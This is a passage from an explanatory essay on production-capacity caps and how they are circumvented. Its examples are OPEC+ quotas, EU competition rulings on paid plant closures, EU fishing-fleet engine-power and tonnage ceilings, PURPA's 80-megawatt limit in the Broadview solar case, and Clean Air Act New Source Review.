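Iraq's demand was hard to dismiss because another large producer had just left. The United Arab Emirates quit OPEC and OPEC+ in May 2026, angry about its quotas and planning to increase production sharply. At the end of 2025 its quota was about 3.4 million barrels a day, or 70 percent of the capacity it reported, while Iraq's was around 90 percent of the capacity the consultants found. Setting every quota at the same percentage of capacity would probably have helped the United Arab Emirates more than almost any other member, but it left before the audit was finished.

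A country with a lot of idle capacity has the most to gain from leaving, as long as the other members stay and keep the price up. Because the others have more to fear if such a member leaves, capacity strengthens its bargaining position as well as raising its quota under the formula. In June, Iraqi officials raised the possibility of leaving and then withdrew it, according to World Oil's *Iraq seeks higher OPEC quota amid post-war production push* (2026).

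The 21 remaining members met online on 29 November 2026 to settle the new baselines but failed to agree on them. In the statement quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), they endorsed the assessment "as a reference for determining 2027 production baselines" but gave the countries that objected until the end of March 2027 to keep talking to the consultants. They postponed the decision on quotas to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed. Delegates said existing targets would continue through the first quarter.

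The official reason for the delay was uncertainty about the market, and the wars in Iran and Ukraine did make it uncertain. Jorge Leon, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, pointed out that every country producing below its quota could plausibly call the shortfall temporary. Russia, for example, pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million. Leon expected the group to enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allowed, while the market still had too much oil, as Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports. Quotas that high restrain few members, so the delay did little harm at first.

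The next day, Reuters published *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026). Iraq's oil ministry denied the reports and called its position on capacity purely technical, according to Lee's *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (2026). The consultants' disagreement with Iraq may well be technical, since engineers can differ over how fast a damaged or half-finished field will recover, but with up to $33 billion a year at stake, the question is hard to leave to engineers.

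### Irish beef processors who paid rivals to close

Governments can run a cartel like OPEC without much legal risk, but private companies usually can't. European competition law bans agreements between companies that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. The ban would also cover AI companies that agreed to limit their computing power. An agreement restricts competition *by object* if it is so harmful by nature that the authorities don't have to prove its effect on the market. Even then, it can be exempted if the companies show that it improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

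Companies with too much capacity sometimes argue that they deserve such an exemption. In 2002, the ten largest beef processors in Ireland formed the Beef Industry Development Society (BIDS). Consultants had found that the industry had far more slaughtering capacity than it needed, and a government task force had backed a plan to reduce it. BIDS aimed to cut capacity by 25 percent, or about 420,000 cattle annually, within a year.

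Some processors, which the plan called "goers", would close their plants. Those that remained, the "stayers", would compensate them through a levy of €2 on each animal up to a stayer's usual share of the national total, and €11 on each animal above it. The goers would promise not to process cattle in Ireland for two years and not to let anyone use their sites for processing cattle for five years. They could sell their equipment only to buyers abroad or to stayers, who could use it only as a backup or for spare parts.

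A stayer whose usual share comes to 100,000 cattle a year pays €200,000. If it wins customers from a rival and processes 10,000 more, it owes another €110,000, so growth is profitable only if each extra animal earns more than €11. A single rate for every animal could have raised the same money without making growth so much more expensive.

Ireland's Competition Authority sued to stop the plan and lost in the High Court in 2006. It appealed to the Irish Supreme Court, which asked the European Court of Justice whether the agreement restricted competition by object. BIDS argued that it did not, because the agreement did not fix prices or divide up customers, and it left the stayers free to decide how much to produce.

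The Court of Justice ruled against BIDS in November 2008, in *Competition Authority v Beef Industry Development Society*. It reasoned that each company must decide for itself how to act on the market, whereas these companies had adopted a common policy of paying some processors to leave. Without the agreement, a processor that wanted fuller plants would have had to compete harder or merge with another. The court found that the higher levy discouraged the remaining processors from growing beyond their usual share, and that the limits on sites and equipment kept new competitors out. The processors also wanted to rescue an industry in difficulty, but an agreement can restrict competition by object even if it has other aims.

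The ruling left open whether the benefits could justify an exemption. That question went back to the Irish courts, but BIDS dropped its case in 2011 before they answered it.

### The synthetic fibers agreement

The European Commission had allowed a similar plan in 1984. Western Europe's producers of synthetic textile fibers, including Bayer, Hoechst, ICI and Rhône-Poulenc, had built too many plants before demand weakened in the 1970s. Governments often subsidized loss-making plants to save jobs, so competition alone was slow to close them. In 1978 the producers tried to share out sales as well as cut capacity, but the Commission objected. In 1982 they signed a new agreement to close about 18 percent of their capacity by the end of 1985. Each company committed to specific closures and had to pay compensation if it failed to make them.

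The Commission found that this agreement restricted competition too, since companies normally decide for themselves what to close and when. But it granted an exemption because it expected the remaining plants to run closer to full capacity, which would lower costs. It also thought customers would benefit from a healthier industry that still had to compete with outside producers and other fibers. It made the producers remove provisions that would have coordinated their output and deliveries, and limited the exemption to the period of the closures.

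The difference between capacity and output mattered much here. Suppose the producers had capacity for 100 tonnes and made 70. After an 18 percent cut in capacity they could still make 82, so any of them could respond to a higher price by producing more, without paying its rivals. An Irish processor that stayed in the industry might also have had room to grow, but it would have paid €11 for each extra animal.

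The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because in the fibers case the Commission found a restriction and then excused it, while in BIDS the Court of Justice decided only whether there was a restriction. Still, the 2008 judgment makes such plans riskier for companies. Once a court has found a restriction by object, the companies have to prove that closing plants together brings benefits they couldn't have achieved separately, and that their customers will share in them.

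## Fishing fleets: ceilings on tonnage and engine power

The European Union limits both the size of its fishing fleet and the amount of fish it may catch. Governments can pay fishers to scrap their boats, whereas companies that pay their rivals to close risk breaking competition law. The fleet shrank by 5,058 vessels between 2014 and 2023, and 1,565 of them left with help from EU funds, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Regulation (EU) No 1380/2013* (2026).

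A limit on the catch might be enough if officials could count every fish. In the Northeast Atlantic, the EU sets a total allowable catch for each main stock and divides it into quotas. *How to ensure sustainable fisheries while renewing the EU fishing fleet* (Bastardie, Wakeford and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Mediterranean's many small boats and landing sites make catches harder to check, so governments there rely more on limits on gear and days at sea. A fleet that is too large also creates pressure for higher catch limits. According to the environmental group Seas At Risk, a 1998 review of EU fisheries policy found that the fleet had about 40 percent too much capacity.

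### How the ceilings work

Each of the EU's 22 coastal countries has one ceiling for its fleet's gross tonnage (GT) and another for its engine power in kilowatts. Gross tonnage measures volume, despite its name. For boats of 15 meters or more, it is based on all the enclosed space on board, so cabins count as well as fish holds. Engine power matters because a stronger engine can pull a larger net and reach distant fishing grounds sooner.

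A new boat may join the fleet only after at least as much capacity has left it. To add a trawler of 150 GT with a 400-kilowatt engine, an owner needs 150 GT and 400 kilowatts from boats that have already left the fleet, possibly years earlier. If the government paid to scrap a boat, nobody may reuse its capacity, and the country's ceiling falls by the same amount.

Each country decides how owners obtain the capacity they need. In Spain they can buy it from the state or from someone who has scrapped or exported a boat, so horsepower has a scarcity value.

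### Large engines with small certificates

An owner can install a large engine and have it *derated*, which means reducing its maximum power, for example by limiting its fuel supply or speed. British guidance, *Background and further information*, lets owners register the lower figure, normally no less than 75 percent of the engine's maximum. A 400-kilowatt engine could therefore be registered at 300. The reduction is supposed to be permanent, but if the owner can reverse it, the boat has a third more power available than its papers show.

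Extra engine power can be cheap. Xavier Miró, a trawler owner in the Spanish port of Palamós, told Green European Journal that a supplier had offered him 500 horsepower for 12 million pesetas or 700 for 13 million. He took the 700, although his boat is registered at 427.9. Another owner there, Gerard Figueres, said the first boat to reach the fishing grounds chooses where to fish. When some owners bought bigger engines in the late twentieth century, others did the same to keep up.

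A study for the European Commission, published in 2019, measured engines on 68 vessels in 14 countries. Inspectors attached strain gauges to the propeller shaft to measure torque, the twisting force, and also recorded how fast the shaft turned:

power = 2π × torque × turns per second

A shaft that turns five times a second with a torque of 10,000 newton-meters delivers about 314 kilowatts. If the engine is certified for 220 kilowatts, it is producing over 40 percent more than that, even before allowing for energy lost in the gearbox.

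Changeur, in *An external Commission study recommends improving engine power verification of vessels*, reports that measured engine power exceeded certified power in 51 percent of the checks, and that another 16 percent of the vessels showed indirect signs of a violation. But the vessels were not a random sample of the EU fleet. Irish officials said that EU-appointed inspectors had selected them. According to Siggins (2019), in *EU Report on Fishing Vessel Engine Power*, the inspectors concentrated on particular kinds of fishing, such as North Sea beam trawling, and the Commission's consultants had also been asked to follow up complaints about part of the Spanish fleet and one Irish vessel.

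Following up complaints probably raised the share of violations found, while other problems may have lowered it. Irish owners may have had early warning of the inspections, and one skipper refused to run his boat at full power. A French vessel evaded inspection, and the consultants could not check any boats in Greece. The 51 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for the whole fleet, but violations occurred in too many countries and types of vessel for the problem to be purely local.

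Oceana's *Engines Under Control* (2025) found even more violations among 50 trawlers and purse seiners (boats that surround a school of fish with a net) in the Spanish Mediterranean. It concluded that 94 percent apparently had more power than their certificates stated, and that 20 percent exceeded the legal maximum of 904 horsepower for trawlers or 455 for purse seiners. The boats were certified for a total of 14,393 horsepower but actually had 32,980, according to Oceana's announcement of the results (2025). On average, each boat was certified for 288 horsepower but had 660.

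Oceana, a conservation group, gathered its evidence from dock visits, interviews, the fleet register and official documents. It does not describe choosing boats at random, and boats known locally for oversized engines may have been easier to find. Trawlers and purse seiners also need a lot of power, so the result is a poor guide to small boats that use lines or pots. The findings are good evidence of large violations on the boats they cover, but a weak basis for estimating how common such violations are across Spain, let alone Europe.

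Underreported engine power also makes it hard to tell whether a country is within its ceiling. If a fleet's registered power is 80 percent of the national limit but its actual power is 30 percent higher than registered, the fleet is at 104 percent of the limit (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026) reports that every coastal country was under its ceilings in December 2024, but adds that a growing number of complaints cast doubt on the engine figures.

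### Who checks the engines

National governments are responsible for certifying engines but can delegate the work to classification societies, private organizations that inspect ships and their equipment. Spain authorizes six, including Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register. A manufacturer, dealer or workshop calls one of them to witness a test. The engine is then sealed at its permitted power, and the society issues a certificate.

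Spanish maritime officials told Green European Journal that some manufacturers or dealers had altered the documents they submitted, and that some owners had tampered with the seals afterward. Josep Antoni Cruz, another Palamós fisher, said his family asked for an honestly labeled engine, but the supplier falsified the data sheet anyway. The certifier DNV replied that its certificates do not cover how engines are operated, and the manufacturer Cummins said owners are responsible for keeping the license accurate. In the Netherlands, the same agency had certified every inspected vessel with an incorrect power figure, and its engineers had apparently replaced seals on important engine parts after certification.

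Governments often checked very little themselves. Only 11 of the 15 countries in the 2019 study had implemented a plan for sampling vessels. Authorities in Germany, Ireland and Scotland questioned whether their inspectors had the legal power to measure an engine on board. Denmark suspended its engine checks in late 2022 and did not restart them in 2023, even though its fisheries agency knew that some mussel boats had illegally large engines.

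In March 2025, national fisheries experts endorsed the European Commission's *Technical guidance for the monitoring, certification and verification of engine power* (2025). The guidance recommends that officials first check whether an engine suits the boat, since a much larger one than it needs is a temptation to cheat. The engine should then be tested before installation, sealed or have its electronic settings protected, and tested again at sea. For boats already fishing, governments should select those with the highest risk of cheating, compare their papers with logbooks and position data, and measure the engine power of any that look suspicious.

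The guidance is not binding, but from 2028 high-risk vessels must carry devices that record engine power continuously. Steven Roos, an engineer whose firm carried out the 2019 study and wrote the guidance, told Green European Journal that some existing boats cannot accommodate the equipment. He expects the rule to affect mainly new vessels.

### Catching more with the same tonnage

Even when owners report engine power accurately, a fleet can catch more without adding tonnage or kilowatts, much as American tobacco growers raised yields on limited acres. Echo sounders help skippers find fish, satellite navigation helps them return to the same spot, and stronger materials allow larger nets. Two small boats together can tow a much bigger net than either could alone. Fisheries scientists call the gradual gain from better equipment "technological creep".

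Bastardie and colleagues report that Maria Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 case studies in 2019 and found that catching power rose by an average of 2 percent a year. At that rate, a fleet with the same nominal capacity has 49 percent more catching power after 20 years (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49). A government would have to shrink the fleet by a third to cancel out this increase. In *New technology allows fleets to double fishing capacity* (2019), Pauly warned that managers who overlook the increase may not realize they are allowing a stock to be depleted.

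Other estimates of the rate run up to 3 percent a year, which compounds to 81 percent over 20 years, while a study of Greek boats found less than 1 percent. Whether the EU fleet's catching power has fallen depends on which rate is right. Between 2014 and 2023, the active fleet's tonnage fell by 12 percent and its engine power by 10 percent. If each unit of capacity caught 2 percent more every year, the smaller fleet would have ended the period with 5 to 8 percent more catching power. At 1 percent a year, it would have had 2 to 4 percent less.

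### A smaller fleet, still out of balance

The *Study on the European Union's fishing fleet*, published in April 2026 by CINEA, the agency that manages the EU's fisheries funding, concludes that the decline in capacity has not fully resolved the imbalance between the fleet and the fish available. To judge balance, scientists divide the rate at which each stock is fished by the rate that would give the largest long-term catch. They then average these ratios for a group of boats, weighting each stock by its share of the group's income. If a group earns 60 percent of its income from a stock fished at 1.5 times the target rate and 40 percent from one fished at half the target, its score is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1. A score above 1 means that the boats depend too much on overfished stocks.

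Bastardie and colleagues, who also worked on the EU study, report that 29 of 143 groups of vessels in the North Atlantic were out of balance by this measure in 2022. In the Mediterranean and Black Sea, 88 percent of the vessels with enough data were out of balance, although the balance was improving for most of them.

Fish stocks have recovered somewhat. The share of assessed Northeast Atlantic stocks that were overfished fell from 67.5 percent in 2003 to 31 percent in 2024. But the European Commission credits limits on fishing effort, better monitoring and catch limits that follow scientific advice, so the recovery is weak evidence that the capacity ceilings worked.

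The ceilings may have contributed little because they are well above the present fleet. Burant (2026), in *Can the EU Fishing Fleet Be Decarbonised Without Raising Capacity Ceilings?*, gives the tonnage for 2024:

| Country | Ceiling (GT) | Active fleet (GT) | Registered but inactive (GT) | Active fleet as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 35,751 | 33,385 | 1,256 | 93% |
| Italy | 156,148 | 125,907 | 15,046 | 81% |
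| Spain | 398,583 | 298,667 | 19,268 | 75% |
| France | 214,282 | 134,087 | 4,505 | 63% |
| Latvia | 44,134 | 15,915 | 6,166 | 36% |
| All 22 countries | 1,666,522 | 1,117,774 | 117,514 | 67% |

Even counting inactive boats, the EU's registered fleet could grow by about 35 percent before every country reached its ceiling. This gap exists because the ceilings were set when fleets were larger and did not fall when owners retired boats without public aid. EU law does not restrict the use of this unused capacity.

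An individual owner may still find capacity scarce, because national rules determine who can use the reserve. Some countries let the owner of a retired boat keep or sell its capacity for a time. In 2022 Spain raised the maximum power for a trawler to 904 horsepower. Miró could now legally register his 700-horsepower engine, but he would have to obtain another 272 horsepower of capacity. Experts told Green European Journal that there might not be enough capacity for sale if every Spanish owner tried to do the same.

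### Space for cabins and cleaner engines

Fishing companies want more tonnage partly to make boats safer and more comfortable. The average registered vessel was almost 35 years old in 2023. A covered deck protects the crew from the sea, and larger cabins let them rest, but both add to a boat's gross tonnage. If the owner has to stay within the boat's existing tonnage, the extra space may come out of the fish hold, so the boat fills up and has to return to port sooner.

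Cleaner engines raise the same problem. Batteries are bulky, and methanol needs about twice as much storage as diesel for the same energy, plus safety spaces around the tank. Burant calculates that a 5-cubic-meter methanol tank with a 60-centimeter gap on five sides takes up 19.6 cubic meters. A 500-cubic-meter tank with the same gap takes up 712 cubic meters, so the safety spaces are a much greater burden on small boats.

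Burant modeled a switch to cleaner fuels across 602 groups of vessels. The most ambitious scenario raised the fleet's tonnage by 16.7 percent, and even then only Poland exceeded its ceiling, by about 6 percent. Seas At Risk, which opposes higher ceilings, commissioned the study, but the study's central point follows from the official tonnage figures. Industry has a stronger case where national rules prevent individual owners from using the spare tonnage.

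Another proposal is to stop counting space that does not help a boat catch fish, such as cabins and battery rooms. Bastardie and colleagues think this deserves study, but warn that extra capacity would be extremely hard to take back. Moving equipment out of the hold also makes room for more fish, so a battery room can indirectly increase the catch.

Spain tried something similar between 2003 and 2013, granting 3,776 GT of extra "safety tonnage". Boats over 15 meters could increase their tonnage by 35 to 70 percent, but could add only 10 percent to the volume below deck. Owners therefore put enclosed spaces, gear and heavy cargo above deck. This raised the boats' center of gravity and made them less stable, so the extra tonnage may have made fishing more dangerous.

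## Power plants: the 80-megawatt limit and the line between repair and expansion

A fishing boat sometimes has a much more powerful engine than its papers show. A power plant can also have parts with much more capacity than the plant's official figure, and in the United States this can be legal.

In many states, a regulated electric utility needs a certificate from the state's utility commission before it builds a power plant, much as a hospital needs a certificate to add beds. The utility is usually a local monopoly, and its customers' bills cover the plant and a return for shareholders. The utility can therefore profit from building more than its customers need, so the commission asks whether they need the plant and whether something cheaper would do.

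The commission judges projects one at a time, while two federal laws set general limits. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) gives privileges to plants with a "power production capacity" of at most 80 megawatts. The Clean Air Act lets old plants run without the permit a new plant needs until the owner makes a large enough change.

### A guaranteed buyer for small plants

Congress passed PURPA during the energy crisis of the late 1970s to reduce the use of fossil fuels. Utilities had been reluctant to buy electricity from small independent producers. The law made them buy it from small plants that run on renewable sources or waste, and exempted those plants from several regulations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which administers the law, based the price on what the utility would otherwise have spent to make or buy the same electricity.

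Under PURPA, anyone may build a plant larger than 80 megawatts, but it has no guaranteed buyer, so developers have a strong reason to stay within the limit. A megawatt measures power, the rate at which a plant delivers electricity. A plant that delivers one megawatt for an hour supplies one megawatt-hour of energy. PURPA limits a plant's power but not the total energy it supplies over time.

Congress foresaw that developers might split a large plant into several small ones, so the 80-megawatt limit also counts any other facilities "located at the same site". The law left FERC to decide what a site is. Under FERC's original rule, two plants shared a site if they had the same or affiliated owners, used the same energy source and stood within a mile of each other. A developer who wanted 320 megawatts could build four plants of 80, each slightly more than a mile from the next, and make the local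 utility buy from all of them. When opponents of two Wyoming wind farms complained in 2012 that a developer had split a single project, FERC refused to consider anything except the distance between the farms.

A complex in Yellowstone County, Montana, shows how much capacity a developer could build despite the 80-megawatt limit. According to the dissenting judge in the D.C. Circuit's *Solar Energy Industries Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025), the complex could deliver 620 megawatts in 2019, cost at least $2 billion and contained four similar solar projects. FERC assessed one of them, Broadview, separately because it was more than a mile from the others.

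FERC changed the test for a shared site in 2020, but Broadview's 2019 application fell under the old rule. Plants with the same owner and energy source still share a site if they are within a mile of each other, and they are always separate if they are at least ten miles apart. In between, FERC presumes that they are separate, but a utility can challenge this with evidence such as shared land, equipment or grid connections. To be safe from a challenge, the developer with four plants in a row would need gaps totaling 30 miles instead of just over three. Splitting became more expensive because longer gaps require more land deals and power lines. A developer with plants three miles apart can also no longer be sure in advance that they qualify.

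### Broadview's panels, battery and inverters

Broadview's design includes 470,000 solar panels that can produce 160 megawatts, twice the legal limit. The panels produce direct current, which devices called inverters must convert to alternating current for the grid. Broadview's inverters can convert no more than 82.5 megawatts, and 2.5 of those go to the plant's own equipment or are lost on the way to the grid, according to projectfinance.law's *FERC opens one door and closes two others*. The plant can therefore deliver 80 megawatts. A battery stores some of the surplus and can release 50 megawatts for up to four hours.

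If Broadview qualified as small, the local utility, NorthWestern Energy, would have to buy its electricity. NorthWestern and the Edison Electric Institute, a trade group for utilities, objected.

FERC rejected Broadview's application in September 2020 by three votes to one. Since 1981 it had measured a plant by its "send-out", the most the whole plant can deliver to the grid. This time it measured only the panels, which had a capacity of 160 megawatts. It thought Congress had not meant to include a plant deliberately designed with so many panels. The dissenting commissioner, Richard Glick, wrote that measuring a single component had "no support in the statute, our precedent, or common sense", as quoted in Energy Central's *Solar + storage defeats IOUs in D.C. Circuit*.

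Six months later, with Glick as chairman, FERC reversed itself in *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing and Setting Aside Prior Order* (2021). It went back to measuring send-out and certified Broadview as a small plant. James Danly, who had voted for the refusal, now agreed that send-out was generally the right measure but thought Broadview still exceeded the limit. According to Reed Smith's *FERC grants QF status to Broadview Solar generation facility* (2021), Danly argued that earlier decisions had allowed for electrical losses but had never covered a plant that generated more than 80 megawatts and stored part of it.

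The utilities sued. The D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the certification because it found the law ambiguous and FERC's reading reasonable. At the time, a doctrine called *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine in June 2024 and sent the Broadview case back so the judges could decide for themselves what the law meant.

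In September 2025 the judges reached the same result by two votes to one. Judge Pillard reasoned that Congress had limited the capacity of a "facility", which means all the parts working together, and that the facility can sell only alternating current. The majority also gave weight to FERC's 1981 decision, which noted that small plants often use standard parts with more capability than the plant as a whole. LexBlog reports that the utilities did not appeal by the December deadline, so the ruling is final.

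### Twice the panels, the same legal capacity

To estimate how much a developer gains by doubling the panels, assume that every day has ten hours of light. The panels produce 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of their rated power in the first five hours, then the same percentages in reverse, for a total equal to five hours at full power. Assume also that the inverters can deliver up to 80 megawatts and that nothing else is lost.

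With 80 megawatts of panels, the plant delivers 80 × 5 = 400 megawatt-hours a day. With 160 megawatts of panels, it could generate 800, but for four hours around noon the panels produce more than the inverters can handle. The inverters block 192 megawatt-hours, so the plant delivers 608. A battery that can absorb 50 megawatts would store 164 of the blocked megawatt-hours for the evening, raising the total to 772.

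| Design | Energy a year (megawatt-hours) | Capacity under the 2025 ruling | Capacity under the dissent | Capacity under the 2020 refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW of panels | 146,000 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 80 MW |
| 160 MW of panels | 222,000 | 80 MW | 80 MW | 160 MW |
| 160 MW of panels and a battery | 282,000 | 80 MW | 130 MW | 160 MW |

Doubling the panels raises the plant's yearly energy by 52 percent, and adding the battery brings the increase to 93 percent. Under the court's reading, neither addition changes the plant's legal capacity, so the developer can increase output by adding equipment the cap doesn't count.

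The output in the example is a little higher than FERC's figures. A plant that delivered 80 megawatts all year would supply 700,800 megawatt-hours, and the design with the battery reaches 40 percent of that. FERC expected Broadview to reach about 35 to 40 percent, compared with 25 to 30 percent for a solar plant without a battery.

### The case for 130 megawatts

Judge Walker, who dissented in both rulings, also rejected the figure of 160 megawatts. Walker counted the electricity the plant could put to use at one moment. At noon it can send 80 megawatts to the grid and 50 to the battery, so Walker put its capacity at 130 megawatts. He argued that the law refers to production, and that the panels have produced the battery's electricity even if it reaches the grid hours later.

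FERC's lawyer had weakened the agency's position at the hearing by accepting that electricity used on site, for example by a factory, would probably count toward capacity. If electricity that never reaches the grid can count, it is hard to explain why electricity that reaches the grid in the evening doesn't. Walker also pointed out that utilities pass the cost of these compulsory purchases on to their customers, and that the size limit restricts those purchases.

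The majority answered that the battery and the panels share the same inverters. When the panels are sending out 80 megawatts, the battery can't add anything, so NorthWestern never receives 130 megawatts. They also noted that a plant burning wood or waste can deliver 80 megawatts around the clock and still count as small. Broadview's battery only brings its solar plant closer to that steady output.

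Walker is right that the utility has to buy more energy. Under the majority's reading, a developer could keep adding panels and batteries until the plant delivered 80 megawatts almost continuously, which is nearly five times the energy of the plain design in the table. But Walker's reading also has an odd result, because it would let Broadview qualify with all 160 megawatts of panels if it had no battery and wasted the surplus. If Congress wanted to limit what utilities must buy, a limit in megawatt-hours a year would do it more directly than either reading.

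### When a repair becomes a modification

The Clean Air Act raises a similar problem, since a plant can pollute more in a year without polluting more in any hour. The act's New Source Review program requires a permit before a company builds a major source of air pollution, which usually means one that could emit at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Meeting the permit's terms can be expensive. In areas with clean air, for example, the company must install the best available pollution controls and show that the new source won't push pollution above national limits.

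Plants that were already running when the program began needed no such permit. Gremillion (2007), in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, traces this grandfathering to an older part of the Act that also favored existing plants. The exemption ends when the owner makes a "major modification", meaning a physical or operational change that significantly increases the plant's emissions.

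The law's definition covers "any physical change", which, taken literally, would include replacing a bolt. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore exempts "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". If a few boiler tubes leak, the owner can replace them during the yearly shutdown. If the owner replaces most of the boiler so that a plant near retirement can run for another twenty years, the work may look more like building a new plant in stages.

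EPA's rules do not define exactly where routine work ends. The agency weighs a project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with EPA that a Wisconsin utility's plan to replace major parts and run an old coal plant past its planned retirement was not routine. In 2003 EPA tried to replace this judgement with a number. A company could treat a replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the unit and met some other conditions. For a unit worth $500 million, that would have allowed a project of up to $100 million. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 2006 because Congress had written "any physical change" into the law. India's licensing officials had more freedom to set a percentage because their law exempted "normal" expansion.

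### Duke Energy and the extra hours

Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy carried out 29 large projects at its power plants without permits, according to the Federalist Society's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*. The work let the plants run for more hours but didn't raise the pollution they emitted per hour. Rabinowitsh notes in a law journal article that Duke did not ask regulators beforehand whether the work needed a permit. The government sued in 2000.

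Suppose a coal unit emits two tons of sulfur dioxide an hour and runs for 5,000 hours a year. Breakdowns keep it idle for much of the remaining time. After an overhaul, it still emits two tons an hour but runs for 7,000 hours a year.

| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons an hour | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hours a year | 5,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Tons a year | 10,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

EPA treats an increase of 40 tons of sulfur dioxide a year as significant. This overhaul exceeds that threshold a hundred times over if one counts the yearly total, which resembles output, but doesn't approach it if one counts the hourly rate, which resembles capacity.

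Duke argued that only the hourly rate mattered. EPA used an hourly test in an older program that sets standards for new and modified equipment, and Congress had given both programs the same definition of "modification". A lower court agreed with Duke that EPA had to interpret the word the same way in both. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007), the Supreme Court overturned that decision without dissent. It held that EPA could give the same word different meanings in programs with different purposes, and that the permit rules could not be read as an hourly test. Duke settled in 2015, fifteen years after the government sued.

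The yearly test fits the purpose better because people downwind breathe more pollution if a plant runs longer. It is harder to apply, though, because the owner has to predict how much the plant will run after a repair and how much of any increase the repair will cause. Hot weather or a competitor's closure could also make the plant run more.

The choice of baseline also matters. EPA lets some industrial plants calculate theirs from emissions up to ten years old. Suppose a factory emitted 1,000 tons a year at its busiest in that period and emits 700 now. If it uses the busy years as its baseline, it can make a change that brings emissions back to 1,000 tons without recording an increase. A factory that had emitted a steady 700 tons would record an increase of 300 for the same change.

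Congress may yet adopt the hourly test. A House committee has approved the *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act*, which would count a change as an increase only if it raised the highest hourly rate the plant could reach. The bill would also exempt projects meant to improve reliability, efficiency or safety, according to Mondaq's *House committee passes significant Clean Air Act amendments*. That exemption would cover the kind of reliability improvement that lets the unit in the table run for another 2,000 hours.

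### Combining changes to stay under a threshold

Owners can avoid a permit by splitting a project, but sometimes combining changes works better. EPA first asks whether a project significantly increases emissions by itself. If it does, the agency checks whether other reductions at the plant offset the increase. Until recently, EPA generally counted only a project's increases in the first step. A 2020 rule lets owners subtract the project's decreases in that step.

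Suppose an increase of 40 tons of a pollutant counts as significant, and a plant makes three changes. One adds 30 tons, another adds 60 and a third removes 25. Under the old method, the 60-ton change would go on to the second step. Under the new one, the owner can combine it with the 25-ton reduction and report an increase of 35 tons. If the 30-ton change counts as a separate project, it is also below the threshold, and the plant adds 65 tons without needing a permit.

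The D.C. Circuit gave this example in its July 2026 opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (available on FindLaw), but still upheld the rule. The judges reasoned that a project whose reductions cancel out its increases does not raise the plant's emissions. Under EPA's guidance, a project should include only "substantially related" activities. State regulators don't have to follow the guidance, but the judges thought the law's definitions and the threat of penalties would deter abuse.

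Timing is also a problem when a company counts reductions it expects in the future. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, was relying on such reductions to build two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit. Until the old units close, they can run alongside the new turbines, and the plant can pollute more than before. The ruling did not decide whether reductions can come too late to count in a particular case. Companies have good reason to use the method where they can, and ALL4, a consultancy that helps them get permits, expects more of them to design projects that stay below the threshold (*Good news on New Source Review*, 2026).

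New plants can also be designed to stay just under a limit. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that a permit for VoltaGrid, a power company serving a Texas data center project, allows 49.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in an area where stricter rules start at 50. Environmental groups threatened to sue over two Texas projects and alleged that companies were dividing projects or limiting them only on paper. The figure of 49.97 shows that somebody designed the permit around the threshold, but a plant that really stays below 50 tons complies with the rule. The accusation that companies split projects is more serious, because several small permits together can allow more pollution than one large plant could emit without the stricter controls.

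EPA also wants to let companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they get a permit. It proposed this change in May 2026 in *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*. APPA, an association of publicly owned utilities, notes that the proposal largely follows draft guidance from 2020 and a letter EPA sent to an Arizona county in 2025. A company might save months, but a regulator may find it harder to refuse a plant once its foundations and buildings are in place, even if the company officially built them at its own risk. EPA had listed a final version among its planned rules for 2026.

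### Did the exemption keep old plants running?

Exempting old plants from pollution controls can make it cheaper to repair one than to replace it. Suppose an old coal unit could run for $36 a megawatt-hour after a thorough overhaul, and a new plant with modern controls would cost $45. The owner would overhaul the old unit. If the overhaul requires a permit and the controls add $12, the old unit costs $48, and the new plant is cheaper.

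Suppose the owner could instead keep the old unit running with small routine repairs, at a cost of $41 because the unit would burn more fuel and break down more often. That is still cheaper than the new plant, so the owner makes the small repairs instead of overhauling the unit. The stricter rule has then prevented an improvement without closing the plant. This is the utilities' main complaint about New Source Review, and it is reasonable when the overhaul would have saved fuel. But if the overhaul mainly lets the plant run longer, blocking it also prevents pollution.

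Economists have found some evidence for both effects. Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated in 1993 that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of American utilities' equipment by about three years, but found no clear increase in emissions as a result. John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone concluded in 2004, using data from the 1980s on factories in New York State, that New Source Review had discouraged owners from modifying existing plants and had done little to make dirty ones close. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that coal plants facing a higher risk of enforcement seemed to invest less, with no clear effect on their emissions.

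The exemption probably kept some plants running longer, but its effect on pollution is less certain. Old plants also stayed open for other reasons. Their owners had already paid for most of the equipment, and a new plant needed land, a grid connection and often a state certificate. Other laws cut pollution from old plants directly, including a 1990 program that required them to hold tradable allowances for their sulfur dioxide emissions.

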